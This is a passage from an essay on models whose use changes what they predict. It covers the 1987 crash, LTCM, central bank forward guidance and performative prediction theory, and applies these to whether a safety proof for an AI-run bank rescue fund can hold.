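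Economists have been just as divided. Baigent and Massaro (2005), in *Derivatives and the 1987 market crash*, argue that only portfolio insurance can plausibly explain the sequence and size of the falls. Fischer Black (1988), in *An Equilibrium Model of the Crash*, instead attributed the crash to changes in investors' tastes and beliefs. Robert Shiller surveyed investors soon after the crash, and many told him they had reacted more to the price falls than to any particular news. If so, investors without any computer model were following much the same rule as portfolio insurers, and the feedback would have been strong even without portfolio insurance.

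Stock markets also fell heavily in countries where hardly anyone used portfolio insurance. An article by Blake, summarised in CFA UK's *From the archives behavioural finance and economics*, suggests that the crash may have had different causes in different places. Excess hedging by portfolio insurers could explain the American fall, fear that market makers would fail seemed the most plausible explanation for Hong Kong, and the London fall looked more like a bursting bubble. The foreign falls show that a market can crash without many portfolio insurers of its own. They are weaker evidence against the insurers' role in New York, because a fall that insurers deepened there could still have frightened investors elsewhere.

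Events on the Tuesday offer a rough test of whether the insurers' selling was pushing the market down. At 12:15 pm, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange suspended trading in its stock-index futures, which closed the insurers' main market. Share prices in New York began to recover, then fell again after the futures market reopened soon after 1 pm. This is what one would expect if the insurers' selling was responsible, but other investors had also been treating low futures prices as a sign that shares would fall, and the suspension removed that sign too. Later that afternoon, companies supported the market by announcing plans to buy back their own shares.

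The evidence favours the view that the insurers didn't start the crash but made it worse, at least in the futures market. The selling rule's model assumed that insurers could sell at the going price. That assumption was false when they most needed it, because a group that makes 40% of the sales in a falling market moves the price, whatever started the fall.

### Long-Term Capital Management

Eleven years later, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) ran into a similar problem, although its managers knew about the 1987 crash and some had traded through it. The bond trader John Meriwether founded the fund, and his partners included Merton and Scholes. LTCM began trading in 1994 and returned 42.8% after fees in 1995 and 40.8% in 1996. In August 1997 it had $126 billion of assets, of which $6.7 billion was its own capital.

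Most of LTCM's positions were convergence trades, bets that two prices will move closer together. For example, Royal Dutch and Shell shared the income of one oil group in a fixed 60:40 split, so their share prices should have had a fixed ratio. But in 1997 Royal Dutch traded at a premium of about 8%. LTCM bought Shell shares and sold borrowed Royal Dutch shares, so it would profit if the premium shrank, whatever happened to the price of oil.

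Such price differences are small, so LTCM borrowed heavily to make trading on them worthwhile. In *Arbitrage*, a chapter of the same book, MacKenzie describes a typical trade in which LTCM took a $5 billion position with only $100–125 million of its own capital. The trade made $35 million, a return of 28–35% on that capital in eight months or less. In early 1998 the fund as a whole had about $27 of assets for every dollar of capital, so a 1% fall in its assets would have cost it about 27% of its capital.

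Other traders copied LTCM. It tried to hide its positions by using different banks for the two sides of a trade, but a bank that saw one side could often guess the other. Many traders also found the same opportunities independently. At first this probably helped LTCM, because more buyers of the cheap asset made prices converge faster. In Italy, the belief that high bond yields were temporary may even have been partly self-fulfilling. Money flowed into Italian bonds, which lowered the government's interest costs and helped the country qualify for European monetary union.

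MacKenzie argues that by 1998 the imitators' overlapping positions had formed a "superportfolio", so a sale by any one of them caused losses for the rest. On 7 July, the investment bank Salomon Brothers announced that it was closing its American arbitrage desk and began selling its positions quickly. On 17 August, Russia defaulted on its rouble debt. Funds with losses in Russia sold other positions to raise cash, which lowered the prices of those positions and forced more funds to sell. Some banks sold because their managers had lost patience, and others because their trading desks had reached a risk limit.

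LTCM lost $550 million on 21 August alone and 44% of its capital over the month. The Royal Dutch premium, which should have shrunk, at times exceeded 17%. Meriwether wrote to his investors on 2 September to report the loss and ask for more money. The letter was on the internet within minutes, and traders began to act on the expectation that LTCM would fail. The price of its hurricane bonds, which pay less if a hurricane strikes, fell by 20% that day, although hurricanes had not become more likely.

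Banks that had bought options from LTCM could demand more collateral if the options rose in value, so they had a reason to value them as highly as they could. These valuations cost LTCM about $1 billion, nearly half of its September losses. At the end of the month, fourteen banks put in $3.6 billion and took 90% of the fund, leaving the previous owners with about a tenth of what their holdings had recently been worth.

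### Imitation, leverage or a bad model?

The usual explanation of these price movements is a flight to quality. After Russia's default, investors everywhere wanted safe assets they could sell easily, and LTCM had mostly bet the other way. MacKenzie accepts that this happened, but he looked for markets where a flight to quality and a sell-off by imitators would have had different effects.

One of his tests uses the swap spread, which is the gap between the fixed interest rate in a swap (a contract to exchange fixed for floating interest payments) and the yield on a similar government bond. A flight to quality should widen the spread everywhere, but imitators closing their copies of LTCM's trades should widen it much more where LTCM had bet that it would narrow. The spreads below are averages in hundredths of a percentage point.

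| Country | LTCM's bet on the spread | June–July 1998 | September 1998 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Narrower | 52 | 92 | 40 |
| United States | Narrower | 41 | 64 | 23 |
| Japan | Neutral overall | 34 | 41 | 7 |
| France | Wider | 17 | 23 | 6 |

Options on share indices showed a similar pattern. Implied volatility rose by 7 to 10 percentage points in the five markets where LTCM had sold long-dated options, but by only 4.7 points in Japan, where it had not. MacKenzie had data for nine of LTCM's thirteen main positions. All nine fitted his explanation. Five were inconsistent with a flight to quality alone, and the other four may have been too.

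These tests have weaknesses. Most of the price data came from JWM Partners, Meriwether's next fund, whose partners had an interest in showing that their judgement was not to blame. Nobody knows exactly what the imitators held, so MacKenzie used LTCM's own portfolio as a stand-in. As he acknowledges, fear that LTCM would collapse would have moved September prices in the same way as sales by imitators. But in either case, prices depended on which assets LTCM held, and its models had treated those prices as independent of its own trading.

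He also compares 1998 with September 2001, when the attacks on the United States caused another flight to quality. The traders he interviewed estimated that convergence trades then involved perhaps a tenth as much capital. No large hedge fund failed, and JWM Partners roughly broke even. JWM had borrowed less than LTCM, so its lower leverage could also explain its survival.

The leverage explanation has many supporters. Jacobs (1999), in *The Journal of Investing*, blames LTCM's heavy borrowing on the apparent infallibility of its models. MacKenzie replies that leverage explains why LTCM was vulnerable but not why prices moved against it, and that the five largest American investment banks had about the same leverage on average. The comparison with the banks shows only that such leverage was common, and there were rumours that autumn that the investment bank Lehman Brothers would fail too.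 Imitation and leverage are also compatible explanations, because borrowing forced many of the imitators to sell.

MacKenzie argues, against the popular view, that LTCM did not trust its models blindly. The fund had measured correlations of 0.1 or less between its positions over five years. Its managers used about 0.3 in their risk model because they knew that arbitrage traders, including themselves, would create some correlation by holding the same positions. The model predicted annual volatility of 14.5%, and actual volatility before the crisis was 11%.

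The risk model was cautious but still wrong. In the crisis, the correlations rose to about 0.7. For thirteen equal positions, an increase from 0.3 to 0.7 raises the standard deviation of the total by about 43%. An annual volatility of 14.5% is about 4.2% a month, so the August loss of 44% was more than ten standard deviations, and would still have been more than seven with the higher correlations. So the individual prices must also have moved much further than LTCM had allowed for, as one would expect if many funds were selling the same assets at once.

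LTCM had also tested its portfolio against disasters such as a stock market crash, an Italian default and the failure of European monetary union. The scenarios that MacKenzie lists do not include a rush by other funds to close the same trades. LTCM's five years of data could not have shown the correlations such a rush would produce, because the funds that copied LTCM were still building up their positions during those years.

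## What do central banks show about a large actor whose model is known?

Long-Term Capital Management hid its trades because it lost money when other traders guessed them. Central banks, by contrast, have mostly become more open. Since about 1990, many have begun to publish their goals, forecasts and even plans for interest rates, because they want people to respond.

A central bank sets a short-term interest rate that affects what nearly everyone in the country pays to borrow. It uses explicit mathematical models, and traders study its statements for hints about its next decision. This makes it the closest existing case to an AI that acts on a verified model of society while the people in the model watch.

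Central banks differ in important ways from an AI that acts on a model of society. The Federal Reserve (the Fed) normally decides on interest rates eight times a year, while an AI could change its actions every second. The Fed mainly controls one interest rate, while an AI could set a different price for each of a million customers. The Fed's chair has to answer to Congress, and colleagues can vote against him. No central bank has to prove that a decision is safe before making it, and if a decision turns out badly, the bank can change course at the next meeting.

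### From secrecy to published forecasts

The Fed used to leave traders to work out its decisions from its dealings in the money market. On 4 February 1994, it issued its first post-meeting statement, announcing its first rate increase in five years. Rugaber (2026), in *Warsh's gamble*, notes that the increase surprised investors and that the Dow Jones index fell by 2.4% that day.

New Zealand adopted a formal inflation target in 1990, and its central bank began publishing a forecast of its own interest rate in 1997. Norway's central bank did the same in 2005 and Sweden's in 2007. The Fed adopted a formal inflation target in 2012, according to Brookings' *Rethinking Fed operations* (2026). That year it also began publishing the "dot plot", a chart of where each policymaker thinks the interest rate should be in the coming years.

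Woodford, in *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy*, describes how the central banks of Britain, Sweden, Norway and New Zealand project the economy based on how they intend to set interest rates, and use the projections to explain their decisions in public. To make a projection, a bank has to decide what to assume about its own future behaviour. Suppose it forecasts 4% inflation, assuming its interest rate stays the same. If it then raises the rate because of the forecast, inflation will probably come in below 4%, and the forecast will be wrong because the bank acted on it. A forecast based on the bank's intended rates avoids this problem.

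Publishing a target can also help the bank reach it. If firms expect 2% inflation, many will raise their prices by about 2%, which is a mild case of a model becoming more accurate because people use it.

Traders became much better at predicting the Fed's decisions. According to Rugaber, recent chairs signalled their next moves clearly enough that markets largely anticipated them. But central banks still weren't good at predicting their own decisions more than a few months ahead. Charles Goodhart and Wen Bin Lim, in *Interest Rate Forecasts* (2011), found that the New Zealand central bank's interest rate forecasts were excellent for the coming quarter, reasonable for the one after and useless beyond that. Sweden's central bank forecast in 2011 that its rate would rise over the next few years, but by February 2015 it had cut the rate below zero. The Cato Institute's *Marc Andreessen's Comments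 Make the Case for a Rules-Based Fed* complains that the Fed saw no chance of raising its rate in early 2026 but was heading for a second increase by the end of the year.

Inflation also became harder to predict in one respect. It was calmer from the mid-1980s, so forecast errors shrank, but forecasting models beat simple rules of thumb by less than before. Fujiwara and Hirose (2014), in *Indeterminacy and forecastability*, suggest that the Fed's weak response to inflation before the 1980s had allowed self-fulfilling swings, which followed patterns that forecasters could use. A simpler reason may also be that central banks act to prevent the inflation they foresee, so the inflation that still occurs is mostly what nobody foresaw. An auditor who tested a bank's model on that remaining inflation might find it useless, even if the bank had used the model to prevent the rest.

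### Forecasts and promises

A central bank that talks about its future interest rates is giving forward guidance. Campbell, Evans and colleagues (2012), in *Macroeconomic Effects of FOMC Forward Guidance*, distinguish two kinds. (The FOMC is the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets the Fed's rate.) Delphic guidance, named after the Greek oracle, only forecasts the economy and the bank's usual response to it. Odyssean guidance, named after Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast, commits the bank to something it would not usually do. Campbell and colleagues write the interest rate as

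interest rate = g(economic conditions) + deviation

where g is the bank's usual rule. Delphic guidance is about the first term and Odyssean guidance is about the second. When the time comes, the bank will want to break an Odyssean promise, because g describes what it prefers to do (economists call this time inconsistency).

The same announcement can have opposite effects depending on how people understand it. In January 2012, the Fed said that economic conditions would probably justify very low rates at least until late 2014. Firms that took this as a forecast of almost three more weak years had a reason to invest less, while firms that took it as a promise to keep rates low even after a recovery had a reason to invest more.

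Forecasters have often become more optimistic about growth and jobs after a surprise announcement of higher rates, when higher rates would normally be expected to make them more pessimistic. Campbell, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes Since the Financial Crisis*, attribute these responses almost entirely to Delphic guidance. Forecasters apparently thought the Fed knew something good about the economy. Much of the movement in expected interest rates on announcement days remained unexplained, so some Odyssean promises may also have influenced expectations.

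An AI's announcements could be just as ambiguous. Suppose the AI that runs the rescue fund for banks doubles the fund. The banks may take this as a promise of more help and hold less cash, or as a sign that the AI expects a worse crisis and hold more. A response function estimated while banks understood such increases in one way would predict the wrong response if they came to understand them in the other.

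### Forecasts that already include the response

*Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (Bernanke and Woodford, 1997) shows that a central bank generally cannot set its interest rate by adjusting it until private inflation forecasts, including those implied by asset prices, exactly match its target. The forecasters know that the bank will respond to their forecasts, so the forecasts already include its response.

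Suppose the target is 2%, and each percentage point added to the interest rate lowers inflation by one point. The forecasters know what inflation would be if the bank did nothing, but the bank sees only their forecast. If the bank always succeeded, the forecast would always be 2%, whether inflation was heading for 4% and the bank needed to raise its rate by two points, or heading for 1% and the bank needed to cut by one point. The bank could not tell these cases apart from the forecast alone, so it could not always succeed.

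The bank could settle for getting close. Suppose it raises its rate by k points for each point by which the forecast exceeds 2%. If inflation would be 4% without action, the forecast is

2 + 2/(1 + k)

The forecast is 3% with k = 1, 2.2% with k = 9 and 2.02% with k = 99. As k grows, inflation gets closer to the target, but the bank has to set its rate based on an ever smaller gap. If it misreads the forecast by an unexpected 0.1 points, its rate will be off by 0.1 points with k = 1, 0.9 points with k = 9 and 9.9 points with k = 99.

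Bernanke and Woodford also find that rules based on forecasts are especially prone to indeterminacy, in which several sets of expectations would each come true if people held them. They conclude that private forecasts may contain useful information, but that a central bank must ultimately rely on an explicit structural model, which represents how the economy works and not only its past patterns.

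An AI could easily make the same mistake, because market prices are a convenient source of data. Suppose the AI sets the size of the rescue fund by the price of insurance against bank failure. Traders who expect a generous fund will sell the insurance cheaply. The AI then sees a low price, concludes that the banks are safe and shrinks the fund. It needs to count the banks' cash to tell safe banks from banks that traders expect it to rescue.

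### Can public information crowd out private knowledge?

Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin argued in 2002 that a central bank can do harm just by publishing what it knows. In their model, each person tries to guess both the state of the economy and what others will guess, as a trader does when she plans to resell a share next week. Each person has a private signal, and everyone sees the same public signal. The public signal helps people predict each other as well as the economy, so they give it more weight than its accuracy justifies.

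Let p be the precision of the public signal as a multiple of the precision of a private one (precision is one divided by the variance of the error), and let c be the weight that people put on matching others. In equilibrium, the weight they give to the public signal is

p / (p + 1 − c)

The gains from matching others cancel out across society, so only the distance between people's guesses and the truth affects total welfare. If the average squared error without a public signal is 1, then with one it is

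(p + (1 − c)²) / (p + 1 − c)²

The results for c = 0.75 are as follows.

| Precision of the public signal (private = 1) | Weight people give it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No public signal | 0% | 1.00 |
| 1/16 | 20% | 1.28 |
| 1/8 | 33% | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 67% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.68 |

So a public signal improves people's guesses only if it is precise enough, and otherwise makes them worse. Svensson (2005), in *Social Value of Public Information*, replied that the result favours transparency. A small increase in the public signal's precision does harm only if p is below (2c − 1)(1 − c), which is never more than 1/8. For this to happen, a central bank would have to know far less about the economy than a typical individual does, which is unlikely for an institution with hundreds of economists. If the public and private signals are equally precise, people are always better off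 having the public signal than not having it. Morris, Shin and Tong, in *Social Value of Public Information*, called Svensson's comment an important contribution that opened the debate about how large the effect is in practice.

An AI that knows enough to run a rescue fund probably knows more about the banking system than a typical depositor, so Svensson's reply should hold for it too. But his reply is about how accurately people guess, and the AI also needs to learn from their guesses. In the model, the average guess is a mixture of the public signal and the truth. With equally precise signals, 80% of it repeats the public signal. The central bank can subtract that part, but recovering the truth from the remaining 20% multiplies any other noise in the average by five. In *Comment on Jeffrey D. Amato and Hyun Song Shin*, Svensson (2003) discusses an earlier warning that central banks could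 degrade private information in this way, and again thinks the underlying result favours transparency.

### Promises that work too well in the model

Lucas wanted economists to include people's expectations in their models. Central banks did so, but the standard models then greatly overstated the effect of promises about future interest rates.

In the simplest version, output and inflation follow

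yₜ = Eₜyₜ₊₁ − σrₜ

πₜ = 0.99 Eₜπₜ₊₁ + κyₜ

Here y is output and r is the interest rate minus expected inflation, both relative to normal, π is inflation, and Eₜ marks what people expect at time t. Households spend more today if they expect to spend more tomorrow, and firms raise prices today if they expect higher prices tomorrow.

Suppose the central bank promises to lower r by one point for a single quarter, five years from now. Output rises by σ immediately and stays there for the whole five years, because nothing in the first equation makes a distant cut matter less than a near one. Firms expect five years of high demand and raise their prices now. Inflation today rises by

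κσ(1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99²⁰) ≈ 19κσ

The model predicts that promising a rate cut for one quarter in the distant future would raise inflation today about nineteen times as much as making the same cut this quarter, which would raise it by κσ.

In 2012, Marco Del Negro, Marc Giannoni and Christina Patterson found that standard models grossly overestimate the effects of forward guidance, a central bank's promises about future interest rates. They named this the forward guidance puzzle. Real households may not hear or believe a promise, and many cannot borrow against future income.

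This matters for guaranteed-safe AI because a model can include people's responses and still get their size wrong. Suppose the AI promises to rescue any bank next year, and its model predicts that reassured depositors will withdraw 12 units instead of 16. If most depositors have never heard of the promise, they may withdraw more than predicted, and the banks could run out of money.

### The Fed says less

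Central bankers can move markets by talking. In May 2013, Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chair, told Congress that the Fed might slow its bond purchases at one of its next few meetings. The yield on ten-year US government bonds rose from about 2% to about 3% by early September, although the Fed kept buying at the same pace until the end of the year.

In 2026 the Fed tried saying less. Kevin Warsh became chair in May, and at his first meeting, on 17 June, the Fed kept its rate between 3.5% and 3.75%, cut its statement from 341 words to 132 and removed all forward guidance. Warsh also left his own forecast out of the dot plot. In April he had told the Senate that the Fed holds on to its published forecasts for longer than it should (ECO, *A nova Fed de Warsh*, 2026).

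His other reason is close to Bernanke and Woodford's argument. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference* (2026), he says that market prices are probably the most important source of information for central bankers, but that central bankers lose this source when markets are only "reflecting back what we've said".

Rugaber reports that the ten-year yield rose from 4.43% to 4.49% that day and fell back the next. The two-year yield, which depends more on traders' expectations of the Fed, rose from 4.05% before the meeting to 4.16% the day after. The S&P 500 fell by 1.2%. Traders also kept looking for guidance. Nine of the eighteen remaining dots pointed to a rate increase by the end of the year, and a reporter told Warsh that the markets had taken this as a signal. Warsh answered that his colleagues had submitted their dots in pencil.

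Over the next six weeks yields rose much further, although the Fed had not changed its rate. Some of the increases were in about the top tenth of changes between meetings over two decades, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026). Warsh welcomed this, saying that traders were learning to "play the ball, not the referee", and thought the lack of guidance may have contributed to the rise. But war in the Middle East was pushing up energy prices and investment in AI was surging, so the rise is weak evidence that traders had begun to rely on their own information.

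The Fed raised its rate to between 3.75% and 4% in September, its first increase in three years, and left it there on 28 October. Warsh suggested in October that the tightening was starting to work, since mortgage and other interest rates had risen. Mint's *Warsh is changing the Fed. Its inflation problem remains* quotes the investor Ali Hassan, who called the refusal to give guidance potentially self-defeating, because short-term yields fell and undid some of the restraint Warsh was counting on. This may be an example of the circularity. Market rates were high partly because traders expected the Fed to raise its own rate. If the Fed takes high market rates as a reason to wait, traders will expect fewer increases, and market rates will fall.

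Mint also distinguishes refusing to commit to a decision from refusing to explain what would justify one. Warsh did both. Axios' *The Warsh Fed's new approach* (2026) reports that in June he declined to say which economic developments would lead to a rate increase. His refusal withholds the policy itself, the rule that connects the Fed's decisions to what it observes. Traders then have to infer the rule from those decisions, and they will have fewer to learn from because the Fed plans only seven votes on interest rates in 2027 and six in 2028. William English, a former Fed official, warns in Kelty's *Silence by Trump's Fed chief risks rattling markets* that communication matters more when meetings are further apart.

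The Fed still publishes some of its thinking. According to the minutes of its October meeting, quoted in Cohen's *Savers and borrowers face more Fed rate hikes, minutes show*, almost all participants thought further rate increases would probably be appropriate. A task force whose leaders include Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, is reviewing how the Fed communicates (Federal Reserve, *Communications*, 2026). Other central banks have chosen to explain more of their reasoning. The European Central Bank gave scenarios a formal place in its strategy in June 2025, and the Bank of England began publishing each committee member's view with its decisions that November.

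### Which lessons carry over to an AI?

The warning about market prices applies to any AI that uses them to judge whether its policy is working. Saying little about the policy doesn't remove the problem, because traders will still guess what the AI is going to do and set prices accordingly.

A central bank's practice of correcting itself is harder to apply to an AI. The Fed has reviewed its decisions every few weeks, yet inflation has been above its target for more than five years. That may be tolerable for a central bank, but a safety guarantee has to hold from the first action. Acting faster would not necessarily help. Many wages change only once a year, so an AI that acted every second could act more than 30 million times before it saw how employers responded, and its early data would be mostly about traders.

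An AI might be able to make more believable promises than a central bank. People doubt a central bank's Odyssean promise because the committee can change its mind, but they could check a proof that an AI will follow a fixed policy. The proof would also make people more willing to rely on the promise. The banks in the imaginary country cut their cash by 0.6 units for each unit of the rescue fund, and they might cut more if they had proof that the fund would pay.

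## Can a model include the effects of its own use?

The first proof about the rescue fund failed because its model treated the amount of cash the banks held as fixed, whatever the AI did. An obvious repair is to add the banks' reaction to the model, but people may then react to the new prediction too. Economists have worried about this circularity for almost a century.

According to Perdomo, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people who hear a forecast can act in ways that make it false. One of his examples was Sherlock Holmes fleeing from Professor Moriarty by train. If Moriarty expects Holmes to ride to Dover, Holmes should get off earlier. If Moriarty works that out, Holmes should ride to Dover after all, and so on without end. Any forecast of where Holmes will get off is wrong once Holmes knows it.

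### Forecasts that come true

Two papers answered this doubt in 1954, one by Herbert Simon on election polls and one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani on market prices. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, sets out their argument. Let P be the published forecast and R(P) what happens once people have heard it. The forecast is correct if

R(P) = P

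Mathematicians call such a P a fixed point of R.

Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Some of her supporters stay at home when she looks safe, so each point by which a published forecast exceeds 50% lowers her share by half a point. If the pollster forecasts 60%, she gets 55%, and if the pollster forecasts 55%, she gets 57.5%. A forecast of 56.7% would be correct.

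A graph shows why such a number exists. The forecast runs along the bottom and the result up the side, both from 0 to 100%. Correct forecasts lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve for R starts on or above the diagonal, because no result is below 0%, and ends on or below it, because no result is above 100%. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani used a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer that extends this argument to several quantities at once.

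If a small change in a forecast can make the outcome jump, there may be no forecast that stays correct once it is published. Suppose a car park's website forecasts each morning how full it will be. If the forecast is below 50%, everyone drives there and it fills up. If the forecast is 50% or more, everyone takes the bus and it stays empty. Every possible forecast is therefore wrong. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with this structure, in which a forecaster who always predicts the last result alternates between 100% and 0% forever.

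Such jumps are common where people act on a cutoff. Public schools, for example, often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below some cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reports that Wisconsin data show a jump in graduation at that cutoff, with students below it much more likely to graduate than students above it.

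Palacio-Vera objects that even if a correct forecast exists, Grunberg and Modigliani's forecasters would need to know all of R to find it, including how far people will believe them. If half of the candidate's supporters ignore polls, for example, the correct forecast is 58% instead of 56.7%. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) showed that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

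Palacio-Vera's own model gives more reason for hope, because the people in it revise expectations that turn out wrong. If enough people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam, forecasters can be right without knowing how many people believe them. If nearly everyone copies what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, the main obstacle is making the forecast credible. A bank run can also have several fixed points, and the forecaster then helps decide which one comes true.

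### The rescue fund with the banks' response inside

A closed-loop model includes both the AI's policy and people's responses to it. For the rescue fund, this takes one line of algebra. Each bank holds 12 units of cash without a fund and cuts 0.6 units for every unit of the fund, so with a fund of F it can pay out

(12 − 0.6F) + F = 12 + 0.4F

Customers withdraw 16 units in a crisis, so the fund, F, has to be at least 10. When F is 10, the banks hold 6 units of their own, and 6 + 10 = 16. A verifier with this model would accept a fund of 10, and the proof already accounts for how the banks will adapt to it.

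The fund has to be twice as large as the AI first proposed because each unit adds only 0.4 units to what a bank can pay. The required size also depends heavily on the figure of 0.6. If banks cut k units for each unit of the fund, and still have cash left to cut, the fund has to be 4/(1 − k), which is 8 units for k = 0.5 and 13.3 for k = 0.7. At k = 0.75 or above, it has to be 16, because the banks keep no cash and the fund pays for every withdrawal. If the AI sets up a fund of 10 and k is actually 0.65, each bank will be half a unit short. The closed-loop proof therefore depends on an accurate estimate of k, which is itself difficult to make before any fund exists.

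The AI could skip this estimate and try to correct itself as it goes. It would set up the fund of 5, count the banks' cash again, set a new fund that covers the remaining gap, and repeat.

| Round | Fund | Cash the banks then hold | Total | Shortfall in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 7.8 | 14.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 8.2 | 7.08 | 15.28 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 8.92 | 6.65 | 15.57 | 0.43 |

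The fund gets closer to 10 in every round but never reaches it. Each time, the verifier can prove that the new fund is enough for the banks as the AI last counted them, but the banks then cut their cash and the guarantee fails. By the tenth round the shortfall is only 0.02 units, which hardly matters in practice, but the shortfall in the first or second round would matter a great deal if a crisis came then.

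A safety margin helps. If the AI adds one spare unit to every new fund, as it did with the first, the funds are 5, 8, 9.8 and 10.88. The first three are still too small, but the fourth is large enough. If the banks respond more strongly, the fund doesn't level off gradually with refitting. With k = 1.2, it grows from 5 to 10 and then to 16, by which time the banks hold no cash.

### Stable models and optimal models

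Machine learning has the same problem. Companies routinely retrain a model when its predictions get worse, and the model's own use may have made them worse. Perdomo and colleagues built a general theory of this, which they called performative prediction.

A model has parameters θ, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The distribution map D gives the distribution of data, D(θ), that appears when someone uses the model with parameters θ. It is a response function whose input is a model rather than a policy. A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model predicts an observation z, for example by the squared error. Write E for the average, and argmin for the value of θ that makes this average smallest. A model θₛ is performatively stable if

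θₛ = argmin E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₛ)

and a model θₒ is performatively optimal if

θₒ = argmin E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

A stable model is the best fit to the data its own use produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. Finding an optimal model requires comparing how well each model would do on the data its own use would produce.

In the rescue fund, θ is the AI's estimate of each bank's cash. The AI sets up a fund of 16 − θ, so the banks hold 12 − 0.6(16 − θ) = 2.4 + 0.6θ. The stable estimate is 6, because if the AI expects 6 units, it sets up a fund of 10, and the banks then hold 6. This estimate is also optimal, since its error is zero.

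Stable and optimal predictions can differ when outcomes are partly random. In a case with the same arithmetic as Perdomo and colleagues' biased-coin example, a lender predicts the chance that borrowers will repay. If the lender predicts 50%, then 60% of them repay. Borrowers with better predictions get lower interest rates, so each ten-point increase in the prediction raises repayment by three points. The stable prediction, which matches the repayment rate it produces, is 64.3%. The optimal prediction, which has the lowest average squared error, is 75%, although only 67.5% of borrowers then repay. Its error is 0.225, compared with 0.230 for the stable prediction, because raising the prediction makes repayment less uncertain.

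The stable model is more useful for a safety proof, because a verifier that counts the banks' cash needs a figure that will be accurate once the announcement has been made. Stability is also easier to check than optimality. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that one can test whether a model is stable by refitting it to the data it produces. Certifying that it is optimal requires knowing how people would respond to every other model. But a stable model is only the best fit among the models its builders considered, and it may still fit badly.

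Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model if

εβ/γ < 1

Here ε measures how strongly people respond. If two models differ by a distance d, the data they produce differ by at most εd. The difference between two distributions is the smallest average distance the data would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Training uses the slope of the loss to decide which way to adjust the model, and β limits how quickly this slope changes when the model or the data change. The loss also has to be bowl-shaped, and γ is the bowl's least curvature. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by εβ/γ or less.

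For squared error in the rescue fund, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.6. The ratio is therefore 0.6, which matches the rate at which the fund approached 10 in the table. With k = 1.2, the ratio exceeds 1 and the theorem no longer applies. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail to converge if any one of their conditions is missing.

The theory assumes that the same model produces the same data whenever someone uses it. This may not hold if banks remember earlier increases in the fund. After seeing it grow three times, they may expect a fourth increase and cut their cash before the AI announces it.

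Farina and Perdomo's November 2026 version removes most of these restrictions. A single stable model may not exist, as the car park example shows. Even where one exists, finding it can be PPAD-hard, meaning nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. Farina and Perdomo therefore use many models. Suppose a learning algorithm has low regret, meaning that over T rounds its total loss is not much higher than that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. The builder keeps all T models and draws one at random for each new prediction. Farina and Perdomo prove that this mixture is stable to within Regret/T, however people respond. They extend the result to people who react to the whole history of models.

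For the car park, this means fitting each forecast to the whole record instead of only the last day. The forecasts then settle near 50%, while the car park is full on some days and empty on others. No fixed forecast would have had a lower average error on that record, but a driver still can't tell whether she will find a space.

The rescue fund does no better. If the AI bases each fund on the average of all its earlier counts, the funds are 5, 7, 7.6 and 7.92. All of these are too small, so drawing one at random doesn't help. The theorem limits the average prediction error over many rounds, but the specification requires every bank to survive every crisis.

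### Calibrated forecasts can be the worst available

In a 2025 paper, Perdomo uses a stricter standard than low average error, called multicalibration. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Multicalibration also requires this within many groups, such as small banks and rural banks. Perdomo proved that a learning algorithm can always find such forecasts efficiently, even if people's responses to them are unknown and discontinuous.

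The theorem applies only if outcomes stay within fixed limits, which is rarely a problem, and if forecasts affect only the outcomes, not the information used to make the forecasts. The second condition would fail if an AI predicted a bank's failure from its cash and the bank changed its cash because of earlier forecasts. Farina and Perdomo's later result allows such changes, but it guarantees stability rather than calibration.

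One of the algorithms that Perdomo uses, K29, works as follows.

1. Before each forecast, the algorithm looks up its errors in similar past cases and gives more weight to the more similar ones.
2. If even a forecast of 100% would leave these weighted errors pointing upwards, meaning that past forecasts were too low, it forecasts 100%. If even 0% would leave them pointing downwards, it forecasts 0%. Otherwise it searches for the forecast at which the errors cancel out.
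3. It publishes the forecast, observes the outcome and records the new error.
4. After n rounds, the builder keeps all n forecasting rules and draws one at random for each future case.

The algorithm's errors stay small even against an opponent who sees each forecast and then picks the worst possible outcome. People's responses can't be worse than that, so the algorithm doesn't need information about how they will respond.

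For a list of C tests of calibration, the error after n rounds is at most

√(C/n) + 4√((ln C + ln(1/δ))/n)

except with probability δ. On a scale from 0 to 1, with a thousand tests and δ = 1%, this is about 0.045 after a million rounds. After ten thousand rounds it is 0.45, which is nearly useless. The true error may be much smaller than the bound, but a safety proof can only use the bound. A credit card company can collect a million outcomes in a reasonable time, but a government cannot collect a million banking crises.

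Each of these rounds is a deployment. The algorithm learns only after it publishes a forecast and people act on it. It therefore provides no guarantee before the first action, which is when guaranteed-safe AI requires one. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that someone who knew the distribution map well enough to simulate it could do all the retraining in the simulation. But the guarantee would then again depend on knowing how people respond.

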